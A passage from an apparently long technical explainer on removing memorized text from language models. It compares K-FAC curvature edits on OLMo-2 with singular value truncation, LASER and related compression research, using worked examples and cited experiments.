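where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared changes to the weights. In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the squared change is 9, which again gives 0.45. Low curvature makes each unit of change cheap, but a large deletion can still be expensive.

The edit could instead rank pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$, which gives scores of 0.9, 0, 0 and 2 in the example. At $\rho = 0.6$, it would then keep the 1 and delete the 3, increasing the estimated loss by 0.45 instead of 1.45.

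Methods for compressing networks already use this kind of score. In *EigenDamage*, Wang, Grosse and colleagues (2019) compute $\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$ for every pair, add up the scores along each row and column of $C$, and remove the rows and columns with the lowest totals. In one test, they removed about 97% of the weights of VGG19, an image classifier, and retrained the rest. The network then classified 65.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures correctly, down from 73.3% before pruning. Accuracy was 60.7% when they used the same kind of curvature estimate to remove whole filters without first changing to the eigenvectors. This is decent evidence for choosing deletions along the eigenvectors, but it doesn't show which ranking is best for removing memorized text.

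Unlike compression, which aims to keep the loss as low as possible, a memorization edit is meant to remove something the model has learned. Suppose that training stored a passage as a large coefficient in a direction that other text rarely uses. Ranking components by the predicted increase in loss from deleting them takes the coefficient's size into account and might keep this component, while ranking by curvature mass would delete it. Ranking by curvature mass could therefore remove more recitation, even if it does more harm to ordinary predictions. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to test both rankings on memorized text.

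The reimplementation *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, by Hugging Face user omrifahn, provides code for both formulas and a plan to compare them on the smaller OLMo-2 1B. The project page lists expected results copied from the original paper but no measurements of its own for either formula. The instructions also load a 1B model from the previous OLMo generation, so the results wouldn't have been directly comparable. Nobody appears to have published the comparison, although anyone who has computed $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $C$ for the original edit can compute the other score without new statistics.

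Xiao and colleagues depart from the pairwise ranking in another way, counting a direction as low-curvature only if both of its eigenvectors rank low in their own lists. In the example, the component with coefficient 3 would not qualify despite its small mass, because its gradient eigenvector is the leading one. They concede that this rule may discard usable directions, but it lets them store only the leading eigenvectors of each factor. A pairwise rule needs both full sets and a mask over every pair. This saving matters much more for training, which applies the restriction at every step, than for an edit that runs once.

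### How accurate are the masses?

Even before $C$ comes into it, $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is only an estimate of a pair's curvature. The exact average for the pair, under the same position-by-position treatment, would be

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^\top g)^2\,(v_j^\top a)^2\big]$$

K-FAC averages the squared activations and squared gradients separately, then multiplies the averages. Suppose one token in a hundred has a squared activation of 100 along $v_j$, one in a hundred has a squared gradient of 100 along $u_i$, and all other values are zero. Both eigenvalues are then 1, and so is the mass. But the true average of the product is 100 if the same tokens have both, and zero if no token does.

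A refinement called EK-FAC corrects for this. It keeps the K-FAC eigenvectors and measures the curvature along each pair directly, from the squared gradients of individual examples. *Steering by Influence* uses it, as does *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which estimates how particular training examples affect a model. The K-FAC edit uses the uncorrected product. The correction would require another pass over the data and could move some pairs across the cutoff. Memorized passages are rare in a sample of training text, so errors in the uncorrected product may matter more for this use than for most.

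Comparing masses between layers would be even riskier. *LSVD* (2026), which compresses models that handle images and text, ranks components by the loss that K-FAC predicts. According to its error analysis, this estimate is suitable for comparing components within a layer, but K-FAC can overestimate one layer's curvature and underestimate another's. The K-FAC edit avoids this problem by applying $\rho$ to each matrix separately, but the masses then can't be used to choose which layers to edit.

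Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the procedure without K-FAC, using image classifiers small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher matrix. They added 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels to the CIFAR-10 training set, which a network could learn only by memorizing them. They trained the network until it classified every training image correctly, then kept only the $k$ highest-curvature eigenvectors of one layer at a time.

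In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real pictures, while the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. The basic effect therefore does not depend on K-FAC's approximations, at least in a small vision network. In the last layer, accuracy on real pictures and noise images rose together as $k$ grew, so no choice of $k$ separated the two, and editing that layer would not have helped.

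Merullo and colleagues caution that numerical problems could distort their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues. They say this does not affect the edit, which is reasonable because the edit depends only on whether a pair falls above or below the cutoff. Confusing one tiny mass with another does not change that. Such errors matter more for analyses that compare different parts of the low-curvature range.

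### Settings and computing cost

For OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues chose layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32. They edit the gate and up matrices in each layer and keep 60% of the curvature mass, which they also call "energy". They leave the down matrices unchanged, although they collected statistics for those too. The edit changes six matrices with about 270 million weights in total, just under 4% of the model.

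These settings came from a search over thresholds from 60% to 90% and various sets of up to three layers in the early, middle and late parts of the model. The chosen threshold, 60%, was the lowest tested, so a stronger edit might have done better. The search also covered only some of the 5,488 ways to choose up to three of the model's 32 layers.

The settings do not carry over to other models. For a 12-layer image classifier, the search led to the up and down matrices in the first and last layers, with a threshold of 75%. omrifahn could not find the layers used for OLMo-2 1B in the paper and guessed layers 11 to 13 by scaling the 7B choice to the 1B model's 16 layers.

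Collecting the statistics takes one forward and one backward pass over the 20 million tokens. The project page for *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* allows about two hours for this on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and the accompanying instructions estimate 20 minutes for a 1B model. Neither figure is a measurement, but both are far less than the time it takes to train a model.

Memory is also manageable. The gate and up matrices in a layer receive the same input, so they share one $A$. The six edited matrices therefore need three $A$ matrices and six $G$ matrices, which take about 3 gigabytes in total at standard precision. The eigendecompositions add a little computing time, but they can be reused for every threshold. Most of the remaining work is the search, because each candidate edit has to be applied to the model, which must then generate text.

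The original team's published code is a safer starting point for repeating the K-FAC edit than a written description. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that K-FAC comes in many variants, and that implementations are easy to get wrong and hard to test.

### How unsupervised is the edit?

The K-FAC edit computes its curvature statistics from a random sample of training text in which nobody has marked the memorized parts, so it needs no forget set in the usual sense. It computes the gradients using next tokens supplied by the model instead of the real ones. The method doesn't raise the loss on chosen passages or train a mask or other parameters.

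The search for the K-FAC edit's layers and thresholds does need known memorized passages. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 of them from Dolma, part of OLMo's training data, using their usual exact-match test, and removed near-duplicates such as templated code and comments. They used half of the passages for the search and also as BalancedSubnet's forget set. They kept the other half for testing, along with a separate set of famous quotations not used in the search.

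The known passages influence the K-FAC edit much less than they would an ordinary targeted method. They determine a handful of settings, which are too few to store the wording of 500 passages, so the edit can only affect those passages through a general rule. But using them to choose the settings can still tune that rule to a type of text. For example, a search for settings using poems or licences might have favoured different layers than a search using miscellaneous web pages.

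The need for labeled examples of memorized text also limits who can use the method. A developer with access to the training data can find memorized passages by running the model on it. Someone who has only the weights would have to guess which texts the model recites. Goodfire hopes researchers can later choose the settings from dataset statistics alone, and Merullo and colleagues suggest that a better understanding of the layers might remove the need for labels.

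Labels could also matter when choosing text for the curvature estimate. Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures wrong labels, which the network had to memorize. When they computed the Fisher matrix from only the correctly labelled pictures, its leading eigenvectors related more to the real task than to the wrong labels. This separation weakened in one late layer when they used a sample of all the training data, and it broke down when they ranked eigenvectors from every layer together.

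Computing the cleaner estimate required knowing which labels were wrong. The equivalent for a language model would be to remove memorized passages from the 20 million tokens before computing $A$ and $G$. The K-FAC edit worked without this step, perhaps because memorized passages make up much less than 10% of an ordinary training sample.

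## Why would memorized text sit in low-curvature directions?

The K-FAC edit deletes the flattest components of a weight matrix, and the model then reproduces much less memorized text. Earlier findings seem to support deleting the sharpest components instead, because the loss around memorized examples was unusually sharp. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) gave wrong labels to 1% of the pictures in several training sets, which a classifier can only memorize. They measured the curvature of the loss at each picture, averaged over training. In CIFAR-100, a randomly chosen mislabelled picture had higher curvature than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 90.9% of the time.

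They measured how the loss responds to changes in the input image, whereas the K-FAC edit concerns changes in the weights. Merullo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant here, and the two curvatures are related. If a layer computes $s = Wa$, the loss depends on both $W$ and $a$ only through $s$, so a loss that is sharp in $s$ tends to be sharp in both.

Input curvature predicts memorization of individual examples less well in models that generate images. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* that average curvature over the training images rose as the models came to copy them. But once a model was copying every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model produced it.

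### One example and the average over many

Merullo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by averaging curvature across examples. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 examples. One is memorized and has a curvature of 100 along a direction in weight space that no other example uses. All 10,000 share a second direction, along which each has a curvature of 1. The average curvatures are then 0.01 and 1, so the first direction is 100 times flatter than the second on average, even though it is 100 times sharper for the memorized example. Since the K-FAC edit ranks directions by average curvature, it deletes the memorized example's direction first.

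Merullo and colleagues write that the sharp directions of individual examples "largely cancel in the average". That wording is misleading. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the Fisher matrix gives

$$u^\top F u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(u^\top \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Every term is a square, so no example can offset another. Averaging only dilutes them. (An individual example's Hessian can have negative curvature, so some cancelling could happen there, but K-FAC estimates the Fisher matrix.)

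Diluted curvature still adds up across many memorized examples. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 examples are memorized, each with its own private direction, and that these directions have a combined curvature mass of 1, the same as the shared direction. An edit that keeps 60% of the total mass would keep the shared direction and 20 of the private ones, and delete the other 80. If all 10,000 examples were memorized, the private directions would have a combined mass of 100, and the same edit would keep 5,960 of them. Dilution explains why memorized text ranks low in curvature, but how much an edit removes also depends on how much the model has memorized.

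Memorized text could also look flat because the model is confident about it. When a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one probability $p$, the Fisher value for the score that decides between them is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. Once the model is almost certain of a continuation, small changes to the weights hardly affect its predictions there. *Dead Directions* (2026), a mathematical study of flat directions, shows that the Fisher matrix shrinks toward zero as a model approaches perfect memorization. The empirical version, which uses the real next token, shrinks much faster than the version that the K-FAC edit uses.

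If confidence is the main cause, the loss on a thoroughly memorized passage would be flat even when measured for that passage alone. This need not conflict with Garg and colleagues' result, because they averaged over training, including the period before the network had learned the picture. Computing Fisher matrices for single passages at the end of a language model's training would help distinguish the two explanations.

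### Which text activates the flat directions?

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses low-curvature directions more for memorized text than for other text. They sorted the eigenvectors of the activation matrix $A$ into bands by curvature and compared how strongly each band responded to memorized and non-memorized ("clean") text. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the bottom half of the eigenvectors responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text, and the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to clean text. The bands in between followed the same trend. When they used singular vectors of the weight matrix instead, responses to the two kinds of text differed clearly in a few places, but the differences followed no consistent order across the bands.

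The differences are moderate, and both kinds of text activate both ends of the range. The eigenvectors also come from a sample of ordinary training text, so any unusual text may activate the top band less, whether or not the model has memorized it. OLMo-2's memorized passages are often unusual. Randomly chosen examples include a list of numbers, a table of Spanish verbs and several fragments of HTML tutorials. A comparison with equally unusual text that the model has not memorized would show how much of the difference comes from memorization. The drop in recitation after the edit is stronger evidence, because it shows the effect of removing the low-curvature components.

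In image classifiers, the separation depended on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Under this rule, a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. Merullo and colleagues trained otherwise identical classifiers on data with 10% random labels, varying weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6. The bands generally separated more as weight decay increased, with a jump at around 0.3, the usual setting for that kind of classifier. They link this to an earlier observation by David Yunis and colleagues that weight decay lowers the effective rank of weight matrices, which means that fewer directions account for most of a matrix's effect. Weight decay may therefore push shared computation into a small set of directions and leave exceptions in the rest. If the same holds for language models, the success of a curvature edit would depend partly on the weight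 decay the developer chose before training.

### Examples that a network can only memorize

Bernstein and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in their small image classifiers. They measured how many examples contribute to the curvature along each eigenvector. If $c_i$ is the contribution of example $i$, the participation ratio is

$$\Psi = \frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{n\sum_i c_i^2}$$

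It equals 1 if all $n$ examples contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one contributes.

This ratio fell roughly tenfold from the top eigenvectors to the bottom ones in the first layer of the network that had memorized 500 images of random noise. Real pictures dominated the top eigenvectors and noise images dominated the bottom ones, as dilution predicts.

The network trained with 10% wrong labels did not show this pattern. Mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures contributed in the same proportion along the whole range. One likely reason is that a mislabelled picture of a horse is still an ordinary picture of a horse, and the network processes most of it like any other. Yet when Bernstein and colleagues kept only the leading eigenvectors of the first layer, the network still treated the two groups differently, giving mislabelled pictures their true labels well above chance. So dilution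 of the pictures' own curvature can't be the whole explanation.

They also tested whether each memorized example has a direction to itself. They computed the Fisher matrix of one image at a time, removed its leading eigenvectors from the weights, and checked the network's accuracy on other images. Removing nine eigenvectors for a mislabelled picture hardly affected the rest, and the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabelled pictures their assigned wrong labels. But removing nine for a noise image lowered accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Accuracy on the real training pictures stayed at 100%, and accuracy on new pictures fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%.

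The noise images evidently shared directions that real pictures hardly used. These directions would still look flat on average because the noise images made up only about 1% of the training data. Hundreds of memorized, near-identical web templates could likewise share a few directions, and an edit might remove the templates together.

A third experiment used a small transformer. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs related by $y = w \cdot x$, and the network had to work out the hidden vector $w$ from the earlier pairs to predict the last $y$. The network was trained on a limited set of vectors. It first learned to handle new ones, then memorized the training set and lost some of that ability. When Bernstein and colleagues kept only the leading Fisher eigenvectors of the MLP in the second of three blocks, the network recovered about half of what it had lost on new vectors and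 did worse on the memorized ones. The same edit anywhere else made both worse. This supports the idea that flat directions in some MLP layers hold memorized content, although this network had memorized vectors rather than text.

Dilution may also explain why including mislabelled pictures in the Fisher sample weakened the separation in a late layer. If memorized examples make up a tenth of the sample and share directions, dilution reduces their curvature only tenfold.

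### A version that can be solved exactly

Bernstein and colleagues also constructed a linear model in which the effect can be derived algebraically. In its simplest form, each example has one informative feature, $s = \mu u$, where $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $d$ "barcode" features drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The barcode features identify the example but carry no information about its label. The correct label is $au$, and each training label has the wrong sign with probability $p$.

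Linear regression on $n$ examples gives the barcodes nonzero weights, because they happen to correlate with the errors in the labels. That is how the model memorizes the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

$$\Delta R = 4a^2p(1-p)\,\frac{d}{n-d-2}$$

With $a = 1$, 10% wrong labels, 100 barcode features and 1,000 examples, the improvement is about 0.040. With 10,000 examples it drops to 0.0036, because chance correlations shrink as the data grow.

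With the same numbers and a suitably scaled squared-error loss, an example has a curvature of about 100 along its own barcode. The other barcodes barely overlap with it and contribute about 1 each, so averaging over 1,000 examples dilutes the curvature to about 1.1. An informative feature with variance $\mu^2 = 4$ contributes 4 for every example, so its average stays at 4. Ranking directions by curvature therefore separates the label from the barcodes.

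The separation fails unless the informative feature's variance exceeds $1 + \sqrt{d/(n-1)}$, or about 1.32 in this example. Below that, the leading eigenvectors mix the informative feature with the barcodes, so deleting flat directions also removes useful information. When few labels are wrong, the best choice is to delete nothing.

This model explains how an edit can improve a classifier by making it forget wrong labels. The improvement need not carry over to language models, because a language model that reproduces a memorized passage is correctly predicting real text.

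### Rare but useful skills

If dilution is the right explanation, low curvature is a sign that a direction is rarely used, but only weak evidence that it holds verbatim text. Goodfire accepts this, describing low-curvature directions as holding "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns". Merullo and colleagues add that some of these directions might hold precise and sophisticated structure. They found that the edit barely changed accuracy on the most common kinds of facts, while accuracy on the rarest, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%.

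An experiment by Xiao and colleagues is a good test of whether low-curvature directions can hold general skills. They estimated curvature for Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, from 256 examples of web text, then trained the model on mathematics while allowing changes only in low-curvature directions. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 0 to 36.9%, the same score as after unrestricted training. Its average score on three general knowledge tests fell from 24.2% to 22.9%, compared with 18.1% after unrestricted training. On programming, the restricted model did worse than the unrestricted one on one test (17.1% against 20.7%) and better on the other (22.2% against 19.3%).

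So a direction that is flat for web text can still hold a skill that works on new problems. But Xiao and colleagues forced the skill into those directions, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training puts skills there. The directions might also not be flat for mathematical text. If so, including more examples of a skill in the curvature sample might protect it from the K-FAC edit, though the edit might then spare more memorized text too.

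The problem may be greater in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on a synthetic mixture of tasks in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, and found that smaller models devoted their neurons to frequent or simple tasks. Larger models may use their extra capacity for rare tasks. Curvature averaged over ordinary text would give those tasks little weight, so an edit based on that average could damage the model's ability to do them.

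### Passages repeated many times

In the classifier experiments, memorized examples are one-off exceptions, but language models usually recite text that was repeated in training. *Memory Dial* (2026), which trains models under adjustable pressure to memorize, finds that they memorize frequent sequences under less pressure than rare ones. This may be partly because common words are easier to predict even without memorization.

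Repeating a memorized passage in the training data offsets this dilution. In the earlier example, 100 copies of the passage would raise the average curvature of its direction from 0.01 to 1, the same as the shared direction. If this holds in practice, the K-FAC edit should leave the most repeated passages intact, and those are also the ones that models reproduce most readily.

Most memorized passages are probably still far too rare for this to matter. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that 94% of the memorized sequences in their sample from Pythia 6.9B, an open model, occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. A passage at that minimum rate would need a curvature of 5 million along its own direction to add 1 to the average over the training data. The K-FAC sample's 20 million tokens make about 39,000 sequences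 of 512 tokens, so the passage would have less than a 1% chance of being included. If it were missing, all the measured curvature along its direction would come from other text.

The few available examples give mixed support to the prediction that very common passages survive the edit. Afterward, OLMo-2 7B still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, but it could no longer continue "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth* or reproduce the standard description of "Lorem Ipsum", the printers' dummy text, which must be among the most copied passages on the web. Confidence might explain the difference, since near-certain predictions contribute little curvature however often they occur. A proper test would group memorized passages by their number of copies in the training data and compare how many survive in each group.

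### Is there anything separate to delete?

Huang and colleagues dispute the idea that memorized text is stored in its own part of the weights. They continued training pairs of Pythia models from the same checkpoint, adding new sequences to the training data of only one model in each pair. In tests on a model with 160 million weights, the version trained without the sequences correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorized. Better models also memorized more, and ordinary text was generally easier to memorize than the same tokens in random order. These results suggest that models use their general knowledge of language to store and reproduce passages.

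They then copied internal activations from the model that had memorized the sequences into its partner. This could make the partner produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the partner used its own weights for that layer. The figure was only about 30% for a few early layers, which probably held more of the memorized information. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization is so closely tied to general ability that removing it without damaging the model will be very difficult.

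The K-FAC results count against the strongest form of this view, because an edit that chose components by a general rule sharply reduced recitation. But the two accounts are partly compatible. A model may need passage-specific information for only some tokens and predict the others from general patterns of language. Exact recitation then fails if the model gets one of the passage-specific tokens wrong, and greedy decoding often continues with different text from there.

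Suppose 36 of the 48 tokens in a continuation depend on passage-specific information, and an edit reduces the model's accuracy on each of them from 100% to 95%. If the errors are independent, the model would recite the whole continuation only about 16% of the time, although it still has nearly all the information. Slight damage to what the model has stored about a passage can therefore cause a large drop in exact recitation.

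## Can cutting small singular values do the same job without any data?

The K-FAC edit requires running the model on a large sample of text before it can rank the components of a matrix. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value truncation, which ranks components from the weights alone. On OLMo-2 7B, truncation suppressed recitation about as well as the K-FAC edit, although the two methods can rank the same components in opposite orders.

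### Close in weights, not in behaviour

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, l_i r_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The right singular vectors $r_i$ are perpendicular directions in the input, and the left singular vectors $l_i$ are perpendicular directions in the output. Component $i$ multiplies the amount of $r_i$ in the input by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and adds the result to the output along $l_i$. K-FAC components have the same form, but K-FAC pairs every input direction with every output direction. The SVD pairs each input direction with only one output direction, so a gate matrix in OLMo-2 7B has 4,096 components instead of K-FAC's 45 million.

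The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. Truncation to rank $k$ keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank $k$ is closer to the original in squared error, which comes to

$$\lVert W - W_k \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2$$

This error measures how much the weights have changed. It counts all input directions equally, although real text activates some of them constantly and others hardly at all.

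The matrix from the K-FAC example, $W = \text{diag}(3, 1)$, has singular values 3 and 1. Truncating it to rank one keeps the 3 and drops the 1, for a squared error of 1. At $\rho = 0.9$, the K-FAC edit dropped the 3 and kept the 1, for a squared error of 9. But the K-FAC edit has a smaller predicted increase in loss, 0.45 compared with 1.0 for truncation.

The two methods agree when the matrix's large singular directions line up with common activations and large gradients. If the singular vectors are also the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, in the same order, the K-FAC coefficients form a diagonal matrix with the largest singular values first, and the edit keeps the first few. Swapping the two activation eigenvalues in the example makes the methods agree. The K-FAC edit then keeps the 3 and drops the 1, with a predicted loss increase of 0.025.

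Merullo and colleagues suggest that this alignment is why truncation might work as a "data-free method", but they did not test this directly. The explanation is plausible because each training step adds products of gradients and activations to the matrix, which should build up the components that common inputs use. Their measurements of how singular vectors respond to text give it mixed support. The gate matrix around layer 20 separated memorized from other text well, but in the last layer the top tenth of singular vectors responded 26% more strongly to memorized text, so truncation there would keep the directions it is supposed to delete.

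### Better answers after truncation

Compression methods use truncation because a matrix of low rank can be stored as two thinner ones. Truncation usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that it could raise accuracy. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), truncates one matrix in one layer and searches for the matrix, layer and rank that give the best score on a task.

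The clearest gain came from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as a person's mother tongue. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 13.1% to 24.0%. Truncating the matrix that feeds into the MLP raised perplexity on the model's training data from 4.8 to 5.0. Truncating early MLP layers did harm, and gains appeared only from about layer 20 of roughly 27.

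Llama 2 7B improved less on the same questions, from 35.6% to 37.6%, and GPT-J's score on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions, barely changed, going from 19.6% to 19.5%. In a test of predicting gender from short biographies, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20. Task accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether truncation has preserved the model's probabilities.

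Sharma and colleagues describe LASER as requiring no additional data. This is true of the truncation itself, but they chose its settings using labelled answers from 20% of each dataset.

To see what the components with small singular values held, they removed the large ones instead. On questions the model had answered correctly only after truncation, it now gave either common words such as "the" and "of", or wrong answers of the right type. They suspect that the small components interfere with an answer that the large ones already contain. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) supports part of this account. It links the common words to simple statistics about which word tends to follow another, and finds that truncating MLP layers shifts the model toward answers it can infer from the context.

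LASER's gains were largest for facts that appear rarely in the training data, whereas the K-FAC edit caused the biggest losses on the rarest kinds of facts. This may be partly because LASER keeps whichever truncation lets the model answer the most questions correctly, while Merullo and colleagues were looking for an edit that stops recitation. Either way, LASER's results are evidence against the simple view that large singular values hold general skills and small ones hold rare content.

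### Rank and generalization

That picture owes something to Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, who tracked singular values during training in models for images, speech and text. They found a consistent bias toward low effective rank, which weight decay strengthened. Effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread:

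$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the full rank if all the singular values are equal. For the matrix with singular values 3 and 1, it is about 1.75.

A later text on the same experiments, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), connects low rank with generalization. One case is "grokking", in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later learns to handle new ones. Without enough weight decay, neither the low-rank weights nor the late generalization appeared. Networks that generalized also had clearly different singular values from those that had memorized.

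These comparisons are between whole networks. Truncation depends on the memorized part sitting in the smallest singular values within one network that does both, which the comparisons don't show.

The small singular values of a language model are also not close to zero. *SMoA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, describes pretrained matrices as long-tailed and numerically near full rank, so cutting the tail removes a non-negligible part of the matrix. Developers could shrink the tail during training. In *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), a training penalty on a model with 257 million weights cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10%. It is still unknown whether memorized text would then concentrate in the remaining tail.

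### What was cut from OLMo-2?

For the 7B model, the best truncation that Merullo and colleagues found edits only layer 21, with "pruning ratios" of 0.5 for the gate matrix and 0.005 for the up and down matrices. They never define the ratio, and the two possible readings describe very different edits.

If the ratio counts removed values, the edit cuts the smallest 2,048 of the gate matrix's 4,096 singular values and about 20 from each of the other matrices. The ratio's name suggests this reading, as does the paper's description of truncation as removing the bottom k% of singular values. If so, the gate matrix accounts for almost the whole effect.

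If the ratio is the fraction of singular values kept, the up and down matrices keep only about 20 each. The layer's MLP could then write to only 20 of the 4,096 dimensions of the activation, which comes close to deleting it. This reading matches LASER, whose setting is the fraction of rank kept, and Merullo and colleagues' description of truncation in their image classifier as "keeping only 5%". It also fits the size of the effect better, since removing the weaker half of one gate matrix seems a small change to stop nearly all recitation. This evidence isn't decisive, and the wording for the language model still fits the first reading better. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code and also try deleting the whole MLP in layer 21, because if that worked equally well, the choice of singular values would hardly matter.

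The paper lists search ranges for the K-FAC edit and BalancedSubnet but none for truncation, so it is also unclear how wide the truncation search was. Choosing the layer required known memorized passages, as it did for the K-FAC edit, so only the ranking of singular values needs no data.

### Lost rank and odd text

After truncation, the matrix gives the same output for two inputs that differ only along deleted directions. The difference no longer affects the layer's output, but it remains in the activation to which that output is added.

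Merullo and colleagues note that low-rank truncation can cause a model to drop function words or become incoherent in ways that benchmark scores miss. In one of the only two examples they saw, the truncated model continued a Bible verse with "he a pearl of great price" instead of "he had found one pearl of great price". LASER offers a possible explanation: if small components push the model toward very common words, deleting those components could make it omit such words. Merullo and colleagues suggest that further training might repair the damage, though it could also bring memorized text back.

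They saw no such text from the K-FAC edit, which they say retains full rank, though the method doesn't guarantee this. In the two-by-two example at $\rho = 0.9$, it left a matrix of rank one. The larger example, with 1,000 eigenvalues on each side falling off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, also loses most of its rank. At $\rho = 0.6$, the edit keeps only pairs whose positions $i$ and $j$ multiply to about 1,240 or less, so at least one of the two must be 35 or lower. Every surviving coefficient is therefore in the first 35 rows or the first 35 columns, so the edited matrix has a rank of at most 70. How much rank OLMo-2 loses depends on its actual eigenvalues.

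### When the smallest values matter

Compression research had already found that small singular values can be important. In *Language Model Compression with Weighted Low-Rank Factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, then divided the singular values in each layer into ten groups by size. Removing the smallest tenth hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the second-largest tenth.

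Their remedy, Fisher-weighted factorization, in the notation used here, multiplies each column of $W$ by the square root of that column's total Fisher value, truncates the result, and then undoes the scaling. It uses one factor per column because giving every weight its own factor, though ideal, has no closed-form solution. In the two-by-two example, the columns have total Fisher values of 0.15 and 6. The rescaled singular values are $3\sqrt{0.15} \approx 1.16$ and $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$, so the method now keeps the 1 and drops the 3.

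Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the ranks in BERT's transformer layers and measured its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks. The uncompressed model scored 84.1. Plain truncation reduced this to 42.9, and weighted truncation reduced it to 59.4. Fine-tuning then raised the scores to 80.1 and 82.2, respectively. The weighting helps, but unlike plain truncation, it requires gradients on task data.

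Hsu and colleagues' findings seem to contradict LASER. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) attribute the conflict to the order of fine-tuning and cutting. They removed different tenths of BERT's singular values either before or after fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest values before fine-tuning barely changed final accuracy, but removing them afterwards sharply reduced it. Hsu and colleagues had cut after fine-tuning, while LASER was tested on models without extra fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues warn that cutting small singular values from a model already trained to behave safely could undo that training, but they did not test this.

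Small singular values can also matter in models that haven't been fine-tuned. In one such model, a Pythia with 410 million weights, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from the MLP's up or down matrices raised perplexity more than removing some of the middle tenths did. One reason may be that these matrices aren't square. In a random matrix with the dimensions of OLMo-2's gate matrix, the smallest singular value is about a quarter of the largest. Training can lower a value from that starting point, so a small value may itself have been learned.

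Staats and colleagues also compared right singular vectors with the main directions of the activations. In the gate and up matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors with the largest and smallest singular values matched activation directions. But their measure takes the best match with any activation direction, common or rare, so it can't show whether the vectors with large singular values line up with the common directions, which is the alignment truncation needs.

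### A test on the output matrix

The strongest evidence against ranking singular directions by size comes from a language model's final matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every token. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, removed 5%, 10% and 20% of this matrix's singular directions in ten open models. Removing the smallest directions raised the loss more than removing random ones in every model and at every level, even though it changed the scores less in almost every case.

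Singular values count the whole vocabulary equally, but small score changes affect the prediction mainly when they involve likely tokens. Suppose a model is split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one score by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ moves the scores by a squared distance of $2\epsilon^2$ and changes the prediction by about $\epsilon^2/2$, measured by half the probability-weighted variance of the score changes. The same movement between two tokens that the model considers almost impossible has the same squared distance but hardly affects the prediction. Xu found that the directions with the smallest singular values carry an unusually large share of the difference between the model's two leading candidates.

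Most of the extra damage from cutting the smallest directions fell on the worst-affected tenth of documents, so an average such as perplexity can hide a severe effect on a few texts.

Ranking the same directions by their expected effect on the prediction avoided the problem, and raised the loss less than random removal in all ten models at 10% and 20%. A method that used activation statistics but no gradients did better still in most models. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which inputs are common. The two-by-two example behaves the same way:

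| Ranking | Data needed | Score of the 3 | Score of the 1 | Drops first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value | none | 3 | 1 | the 1 |
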